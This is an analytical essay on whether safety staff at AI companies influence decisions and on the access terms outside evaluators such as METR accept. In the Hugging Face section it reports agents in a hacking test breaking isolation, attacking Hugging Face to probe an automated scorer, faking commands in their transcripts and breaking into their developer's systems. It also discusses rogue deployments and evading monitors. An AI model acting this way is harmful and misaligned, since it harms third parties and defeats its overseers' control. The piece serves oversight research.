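In *Debate*, Ben and Lawrence argued about whether it is ethical to work for a company that is making AI more capable. They took randomly assigned sides and spent under two hours looking for the strongest arguments, so neither was necessarily giving his own opinion. Ben defended such jobs. He argued that a person could justify taking one with a concrete plan for preventing a catastrophe, even if the plan had only a 10% chance of working. He also accepted limiting the damage from inside, or using a senior position to warn the public, as good reasons. He was more reluctant to defend people who only wanted power in case it became useful.

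Ben also doubted that most of these people had a better option. He guessed that AI companies employed about 100 safety researchers and 100 policy researchers, and that outside organisations couldn't hire that many. Most would instead work at another technology company or a trading firm.

A commenter added that if safety-minded people refuse to help the most careful company, a less careful one may take the lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the related argument that a company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly. He calls this the "race to the top". Good evidence for this would be rivals copying a burdensome safety practice soon after the leader adopted it. Many companies did publish safety frameworks, but METR had promoted the idea from outside, so insiders weren't solely responsible.

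### The case against

Opponents of taking safety jobs at AI companies point out that these companies mainly produce more capable AI. They think safety work there mostly helps sell models or gives the company an excuse to keep building them. They also worry about how the job affects the person who takes it.

Lawrence argued that companies tend to hire agreeable people, who underestimate how much their colleagues and pay will influence them, and that ideas such as pausing AI development become unthinkable. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". But over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for slower development. Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, who signed it, guessed that the signers made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier companies. These employees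 were clearly able to consider a slowdown, although signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is easier than objecting alone.

A survey could test more directly whether working at an AI company changes people's opinions about AI risk. Researchers could ask people for their opinions when they receive a job offer and again two years later, then compare those who accepted with those who declined. Without that comparison, a change of opinion might only reflect news about AI.

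The same survey could test whether financial interest keeps people quiet. If it does, staff with valuable unsold shares should be less willing to criticise their employer than similar colleagues without them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, gave up shares so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI later agreed to remove a clause in employee contracts that indefinitely banned disparaging the company. Lawrence thought people kept mentioning Kokotajlo because there were so few similar examples.

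Companies also control what their researchers publish. An employee who makes an important discovery may have signed an agreement not to take it elsewhere, and Lawrence thought only a few senior people had real academic freedom. To judge how serious this is, one would need a list of everything researchers asked to publish and how the company answered, because published papers don't include the ones it refused. Lawrence also claimed that people's research output drops after they join AI companies. Counting papers would be a poor test of that, since a researcher who fixes a fault in a model may have nothing to publish.

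Another argument for joining is that someone should be inside the company to raise the alarm. Opponents reply that companies keep their most sensitive information from new recruits. A whistleblower may also get only one chance, because the company can then move them to less sensitive work. And danger may increase gradually, with no obvious moment to speak up. These are good reasons to doubt a junior recruit's plan to become a whistleblower, but they give a senior researcher who already has access to sensitive information less reason to leave.

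Ben suggested a safeguard against all these pressures. Before starting, a researcher would publish a list of red lines and appoint three trusted outsiders, who would check in every quarter. If two of the three said to quit, the researcher would quit. The proposal would take little effort to try, but Lawrence doubted that people would agree to it, or that companies would hire those who did. He guessed that fewer than ten of the thousands who had joined AI companies citing safety concerns fitted any of Ben's exceptions.

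The case for joining an AI company is strongest for researchers whose project needs an unreleased model and whose employer has agreed to support it. It is much weaker for those who hope to become influential later, because they would need to be promoted without changing their views along the way.

### Decisions that cost the company something

Safety staff easily persuade companies to make changes that also improve the product, so decisions that cost a company money or delay its work are better evidence of their influence.

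*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a long reply from Amodei to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, in which Amodei lists several of Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make one generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks the company probably lost a large part of a several-month lead by waiting. He also says Anthropic's strict biology safeguards are so unpopular that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. His list also includes supporting a California AI safety law and refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

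The Mythos delay is the best candidate for a decision that safety staff influenced. Amodei might not have known there was a reason to wait if Anthropic's researchers hadn't tested the model's hacking ability. But the public evidence doesn't show who proposed the delay, whether anyone opposed it, or when Anthropic had originally planned to release the model. Amodei left OpenAI partly over its approach to safety, so he may not have needed much persuading.

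The company may also have had other motives. thezvi thinks legitimate considerations, not always obvious to the public, forced Anthropic to make several of the decisions on the list. In Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), experts say both companies' warnings appeared partly intended to win public favour and shape their own oversight before selling shares. A commercially useful decision can still be right, but it is weaker evidence that safety staff changed anything.

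OpenAI has made costly decisions too. In autumn 2026 it cancelled its latest model after tests revealed safety problems, and stopped training its most advanced models, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Employees who tested the model presumably deserve some of the credit. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and the company was under heavy pressure from politicians and the public, so it is hard to say how much difference its staff made.

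Employees may have had a clearer effect on what their leaders say. Wang coined the word "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI until safety research catches up, and the July letter used it. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea too. The timing suggests that Coxon had more influence by leaving than he would have by staying, although he added to pressure his colleagues had already created.

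### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known case of a company failing to support its safety researchers. OpenAI set it up in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

Both resigned in May 2024. Leike said the team had been "struggling for compute", that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then closed the team and said it was integrating the researchers more deeply into the rest of its work. According to Transformer, eight people known for their concern about safety had recently left, including two Superalignment researchers whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for allegedly leaking information.

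Ten people, not counting administrative and communications staff, contributed to the team's announcement of research grants in December 2023. By mid-May, only three of them still worked at OpenAI. In July, the company moved one of the three, Aleksander Madry, from head of preparedness, which dealt with catastrophic risks, to a role in AI reasoning. OpenAI said he would still do core safety work, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Another of the three, Collin Burns, had left by late August, Fortune (2024) reports.

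Altman repeated the 20% promise that summer, but for "safety efforts" in general, according to The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute*. This broader promise is much easier to keep, because a company can count ordinary product safety towards it.

The case is good evidence that two senior leaders and a public promise didn't guarantee a safety team the resources it wanted, but it doesn't show that working inside a company is always futile. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he still does alignment research, so he evidently concluded that the problem was his previous employer rather than doing safety work at an AI company.

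### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic used to promise that it would unilaterally pause AI development if it lacked adequate safety measures. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company removed this commitment from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Calvin also criticised a second, weaker framework that contained no binding rules on internal deployment.

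Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. He argues more broadly that Anthropic can influence the rest of the industry only if it remains among the leading developers. On that view, a company that stops alone gives up its influence while its rivals continue. This is a serious argument, but it would count against almost any pause, since a company that pauses always loses some of its lead. It would be more convincing if Anthropic said what evidence would make it stop anyway.

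The change weakened the position of safety staff. Under the old policy, they could point to a missing safeguard and ask the company to keep its word, whereas now they have to persuade its leaders each time. The change doesn't prove that safety staff lost an argument, because some of them may have wanted it.

Most of the Mythos delay came after this change, so Anthropic still sometimes waits when no pledge requires it. But delaying a release is a smaller sacrifice than pausing development, and staff can't count on leaders to make the same choice when a rival is ahead.

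### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson had about as much influence over OpenAI's safety documents as an employee could. In three and a half years, he led the drafting of its current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned in autumn 2026, and The Atlantic published his essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* on 3 October.

Robinson complained that OpenAI released systems and fixed problems as they appeared. He said in a WBOI interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), that this had worked well for chatbots but not for agents that act in the world. He wanted AI companies to work more like airports and nuclear power stations, where one tired person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had experience making aircraft or reactors safe.

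Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, a Romanian report, describes an OpenAI leader who left after three and a half years. He considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but the team was so busy developing and testing systems that it had very little time for anything so ambitious. He concluded that AI companies also needed pressure from outside. If he is right, a safety team can fail to change a company even when nobody is trying to silence it, because each launch uses up its time. OpenAI could check this by measuring how many hours its safety staff spend on work unrelated to the next release.

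OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. But Joshua Achiam, who works there, called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct" in a post quoted by thezvi. He said that practices that were adequate for 2025's models could no longer prevent serious incidents. Because Achiam is a colleague, his agreement makes it harder to dismiss Robinson as merely disgruntled.

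### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the same time, OpenAI fired Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which was examining the incident from outside. Korbak had complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access.

The dispute began on 1 September, when the news site The Information reported, based on a leak, that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI started an investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, whom METR had hired to help with its own investigation. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings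 at the same time and dismissed them.

OpenAI says the employees it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It says it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes public posts in which the researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Both deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

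Wang's case was different. She says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported the incident herself. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the access itself wasn't the problem.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish for legal reasons, and the researchers have an interest in defending themselves. But the company could have given them its reasons in writing, and they say it didn't. An independent reviewer with access to the messages and the company's rules could probably settle most of the dispute.

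The three also wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with others in the field. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with these recommendations. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. That has not happened so far, and in November OpenAI included METR in its programme for embedded evaluators.

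It may be more realistic to worry, as Wang does in a post quoted by The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on". An auditor based at OpenAI would learn much less if nobody there spoke frankly, and might not realise what was missing.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signers accuse the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, has quietly weakened its pledges, and has lobbied for rules that serve its interests.

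The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, MIRI's president Nate Soares and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent supporter of faster AI development. Their views of AI differ so much that they probably don't agree on what a safe company would do. Max Tegmark, a physicist who also signed, told The National (*Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026) that Anthropic's leaders boast to investors about the same self-improvement they warn of in public. Anthropic supports part of this claim in its share filing, where it says that each new version of Claude directly speeds up the development of the next.

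Anthropic didn't immediately respond to The National's request for comment, but Amodei had already given much of its side in his reply to Calvin. He admitted some mistakes but said the costly safety decisions far outweighed the items on Calvin's list. A week after the statement, he wrote that "we may want limits" on self-improvement, and that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely on its own. He didn't say where the limit should be, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

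The statement is mostly about whether Anthropic is safe enough, so it can't show whether safety researchers make a difference there. Anthropic could be dangerous and still be less dangerous than it would be without them. Both questions matter to someone considering a job, because safety work can also help a dangerous project grow.

### Powers that don't depend on goodwill

In most of these cases, safety staff could advise and persuade but depended on others to act. Formal powers would strengthen their position.

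The most obvious power to give safety staff is a veto over releases. Since 2024, OpenAI's board has had a Safety and Security Committee that can delay launches (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*). But a committee can't stop a launch over a problem it hasn't heard about. In a September 2026 letter, Senator Blumenthal's office asked OpenAI when the committee had learned of break-ins by OpenAI's agents, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. A veto over public release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, so safety staff would also need the power to stop training runs and internal use.

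A safety team's influence also depends on whom it reports to. If its head reports to an executive responsible for launches, that executive can overrule an objection before the board hears of it. The head also needs some job security. Madry's successor as OpenAI's head of preparedness left the role in less than a year, apparently by choice, to do hands-on work on healthcare. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI then put safety governance under an advisory group whose leaders serve one-year terms. The company said this balanced experience with fresh perspectives, but such short terms may also make leaders less willing to start a dispute that will last longer than their term.

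A protected computing budget would have helped the Superalignment team. The company would have needed to say what the promised 20% was a share of, when the team would get it, and which work counted. Somebody outside the team's chain of command should then have checked that it arrived. Otherwise, executives could delay it whenever a product needed more chips, without formally breaking the promise.

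Finally, staff need to know what they can disclose and to whom. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how employees may deal with auditors. Such rules would also protect the company's secrets, since employees who know the limits are less likely to cross them by accident. The rules should also require the company to give written reasons for a dismissal and allow an appeal to an independent person. In 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees argued that company governance alone could not overcome the financial incentive to avoid oversight. If they were right, employees need legal protection as well as company rules.

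### Why the famous cases are a biased sample

People hear about safety researchers who resign in protest but seldom about those who persuade a manager to postpone a launch by two weeks, because neither the researcher nor the manager has much reason to announce the delay. Suppose safety staff raise 100 serious objections and the company accepts 70. If the public learns of one accepted objection and six rejected ones, 86% of the objections it knows about were rejected, although the company rejected only 30% overall.

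The bias can also go the other way. Companies like to publicise the occasions when they put safety first, and current employees may be unable to discuss the occasions when they didn't. People who stop raising objections because they expect to lose leave no record. The public cases still show how a safety team can lose its influence, but not how often this happens.

A company could collect better evidence by recording every serious safety objection, what it planned to do before the objection, and what it did afterwards. An outside reviewer could read a random sample of these records. The reviewer should also interview some staff in confidence, because the records would miss any objections that people were afraid to make.

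## What must outside evaluators accept in return for access?

Managers at an AI company can't overrule outside evaluators or move them to another team. But outside evaluators depend on the company for access to almost everything worth examining, and in return they have agreed to limits on what they study, whom they talk to and what they publish. Evaluators with deeper access haven't always had more freedom to report what they found.

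### Researchers with no agreement

Anyone can sign up for a chatbot and test it, but the terms that every user accepts may forbid what a tester needs to do. To find out whether a model will write misleading content, for example, a researcher has to ask it for some. In March 2024 more than 200 AI researchers signed an open letter saying that companies applied their rules against misuse so broadly that researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*.

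The signers wanted a "safe harbor", a promise from companies not to punish responsible research, and a direct way to report flaws. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance said researchers could have an impact only by embarrassing a company in public. The two requests belong together because an attacker can also claim to be doing research, and someone who promptly reports a flaw through an agreed channel is easier to tell from an attacker.

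The pledges and laws of 2026 mostly concern evaluators whom a company has invited or hired. Reuters reports that in September another open letter, eventually signed by more than 200 researchers, set out minimum terms for evaluators, including protection from retaliation. This suggests that the signers thought they lacked such protection. An Illinois law signed in July will require large developers to commission outside audits from 2028, but that requirement doesn't protect researchers whom no company has hired.

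Researchers without an access agreement don't need a company's consent to publish, but their evidence comes only from the public product.

### METR's agreements before and after release

AI companies at first gave METR some non-public access and free computing credits, but without formal arrangements or any commitment to continued access, according to a METR statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists confirming its safety claims, guarding against blind spots and building trust among the company's reasons for inviting outsiders. These aims give a company reason to give evaluators access, but not necessarily to let them publish everything they find.

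For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR says both sides informally understood that OpenAI was checking for confidential information, not judging the conclusions, and that the review changed none of them. METR could publish anything that relied only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on nonpublic information. METR therefore warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

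The informal understanding worked, but it wasn't tested hard, because METR had concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's most serious danger threshold. The understanding might have been harder to uphold if METR had reached a finding that would have delayed the launch.

The terms were slightly different when METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final version, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An evaluator with final approval is in a stronger position because it can refuse changes.

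### Four companies and a silent exit

METR got better publication terms for a larger project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that AI agents at these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. The project also documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

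METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which parts of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, and METR made only minor edits in response.

In return for access, METR let any company leave without the public finding out, at any time before the company had approved the release of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information. METR told readers about a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

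An undisclosed exit can distort the results. Suppose ten companies join a project like this, four have a serious problem, and three of those four leave. The report would find a serious problem at one company out of seven, or 14%, when the true figure was 40%. If the report mentioned that three companies had left, readers would at least know to be careful.

METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected its work. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, was fairly reluctant to contest redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A reader commented on METR's summary that evaluators need these relationships more than the companies need the evaluations.

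METR stands by its conclusions and calls the pilot an excellent step forward, though it wants clearer disclosure standards next time. METR depended on the companies, which gave it a reason to soften its criticism, so its warning about rogue deployments is more credible than its praise for the companies' cooperation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

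On 28 July METR published a list of what outsiders would need to investigate such an incident properly. The next day it agreed terms with OpenAI that provided only some of what it had listed. The investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, describe the terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

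| METR's list | What the investigators got |
| --- | --- |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days at OpenAI, over three visits |
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data, and ideally experiments that leave parts of it out | Neither, since the role of training was out of scope |
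| An assessment of the developer's planned fixes | Out of scope |

OpenAI agreed to seven questions. Six covered which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, about whether the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators couldn't examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, how good OpenAI's safeguards were, or how well the company had investigated itself.

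OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the system the agents later used for messages on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The dates were reasonable for finding out what happened to Hugging Face, but too narrow for finding out how OpenAI lost control of its agents, which arguably matters more to everyone else.

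The main model, an unreleased one that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", produced 1,074 of the 1,196 transcripts (90%) in the fullest set. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. So the investigators could read what the model had done, but couldn't change one part of the situation and see whether it would do the same again. For instance, METR couldn't find out whether the model would have attacked Hugging Face if all its tasks had been possible. AISI had been able to run this kind of test after Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a hacking exercise.

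### Checking the records

OpenAI had planned for only two days on site, but it invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions about the data and noted gaps. The return visits greatly improved the evidence. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of a break-in. Such a sample overrepresents agents that took part in the attack. On the third visit, they received a fuller set, which came from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

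They also checked how complete the fuller set was. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other evaluators could use the same check instead of taking a company's word that it has handed over everything.

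The investigators gave most of the work of reading the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long, to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. METR expects that it missed some of their errors.

Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots. A rival company's model would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to send its transcripts outside the company. Investigators could avoid both problems by running an open model on the developer's own machines, if a good enough one were available.

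The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. At least 7% of the transcripts contained commands that an agent had faked. The examples METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out that others had gone unnoticed.

### Editing the report

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR says the report discloses any other removal by OpenAI that was important to its conclusions.

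METR again admitted that it had considered the consequences of being harsh. It worried that a critical report would discourage companies from inviting investigators after the next incident, and this influenced how it drafted, edited and redacted the report. It stands by its substantive claims, praises OpenAI for sharing more data than it first offered, and thinks the investigation set a good precedent.

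METR's caution is defensible if a milder report leads to several more investigations and a harsher one leads to none. But the same reasoning will apply to each later report, so an evaluator that follows it may never publish a blunt one.

Even so, the investigation corrected the public record. Early accounts, including The Decoder's, said the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal answers to the test. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. Although OpenAI's terms kept the investigators from learning why the agents had come to behave this way, they could still establish much of what the agents had done.

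### Deeper access, less disclosure

Meanwhile, METR and Redwood each had a researcher at OpenAI testing the company's system for monitoring its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. But OpenAI had them escorted on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI and agreed to publish only a broad summary.

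| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face | OpenAI's monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | One model's abilities | Internal agents at four companies | Part of one incident | Weaknesses in one system |
| Time | Before release | One month | Six days on site | Three weeks |
| Main evidence | Model and its raw reasoning | Internal models and company information | Transcripts and messages | Code and documentation |
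| Information from staff | Written answers | Written answers | Nine researchers | Some technical staff |
| Control of the public text | OpenAI approved it | Companies could redact, and METR could say so | OpenAI could redact, and METR could say so | OpenAI could redact, and METR couldn't say so |

METR took no payment from the companies for this work, but it used their models for free. It used roughly $400,000 worth of credits in the Hugging Face investigation alone.

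OpenAI's case for secrecy was strongest in the monitoring test, because a detailed account of the weaknesses could help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, avoid detection. Its case for stopping METR and Redwood from disclosing that it had made redactions was weaker. Knowing that something is missing would be of little use to an attacker, but it would help everyone else judge the summary. The two organisations said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

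### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his plan for slowing AI development, by promising to put independent evaluators inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), this was the only part of the plan that did not depend on rival companies or governments.

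Amodei said these embedded evaluators should have desks, badges, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could talk directly to employees and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give outsiders similar, "employee-like" access.

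Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, who may work alongside a bank's employees. But bank supervisors answer to a regulator with legal powers, and the bank can't replace them with a friendlier team, whereas Anthropic would choose its evaluators and could end the arrangement. Later that month, leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures. The accord doesn't specify how the evaluations should work, and President Trump has called it only "morally binding".

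### The dispute over publication

The companies and evaluators then had to agree on contracts. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have changed its position, at least towards some evaluators.

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while they established a working relationship. This approval right is hard to reconcile with a promise of no editorial control. It could also do the most harm when applied to new firms, because they have less of a reputation to protect and more to gain from pleasing their host.

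OpenAI said it didn't want to approve the full text of reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. If OpenAI keeps to this, future evaluators will have better terms than METR had for its reports on Sol and on the monitoring system.

The companies were mainly worried about trade secrets. An evaluator who has watched one company train a model might later work for a competitor, or say too much to a friend there. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company is developing it, and they use codenames to discuss it.

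An organisation that holds several AI companies' secrets is an attractive target for theft, even if its internal rules are good. METR's *Updates* mentions two security incidents earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Working on the AI company's own devices, as in the monitoring test, is a sensible precaution that reduces an evaluator's independence only slightly.

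Two other measures under discussion would hinder evaluators more. One would have company employees watch the evaluators work. Staff are unlikely to speak frankly about their employer while a colleague listens, and the dismissals at OpenAI that autumn may already have made some of them cautious. The other would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Large evaluation firms could use separate teams, but small nonprofits might have to choose one company, which would make it harder for them to produce another report like the Frontier Risk Report.

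Even companies acting in good faith will sometimes want to redact what readers most need to know. For example, a new training method that makes a model's reasoning harder to read is both a trade secret and a safety problem. An evaluator could report the effect without describing the method, but readers would then have to trust the evaluator's account of how serious the effect was.

### Faculty at Anthropic

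On 18 September Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Faculty would test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators can also check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, which tests of a finished model can't do. The companies announced the partnership before settling the details of access and reporting, and Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for either.

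More than 100 researchers published their own minimum terms on the same day, in the letter that later passed 200 signatures. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they said evaluators shouldn't belong to or answer to AI companies, do other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on the findings. The letter also called for broad access and independent control of findings.

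Accenture doesn't seem to meet the condition about other business. Tom's Guide reports that it has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025. Faculty might still do honest work, but a critical report could harm a commercial relationship that Accenture, its parent company, wants to keep. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

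Anthropic was also negotiating with METR, which would use its own money to take part in some of the embedded work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes that the agreement with Accenture isn't exclusive, and that Accenture plans to evaluate other developers too. Several evaluators with different sources of income would help, because a company would find it harder to influence them all in the same way.

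### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The four agreements are very different. thezvi quotes their terms at length.

Apollo has the most detailed public terms. It will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, which can include the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

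METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment was narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depended on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, with about eight more weeks intended for early 2027. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn least about the models that outsiders can't test themselves.

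Goodfire's agreement looks much like contract work for OpenAI, according to thezvi. The work may still be useful, but the public shouldn't treat it as an independent check.

### Talking to employees

Critics objected most to the limits on whom the assessors can talk to. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee could hardly use that channel to report a problem privately.

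Apollo also can't publish something just because an approved employee said it. OpenAI must formally confirm it, or Apollo must establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report if Apollo can't find other evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

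Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These messages are valuable evidence because people write them without an evaluator in mind. They also contain personal details and product plans, so OpenAI has a reason to refuse full access. It could still let assessors search the channels where staff discuss training runs, safety tests and incidents.

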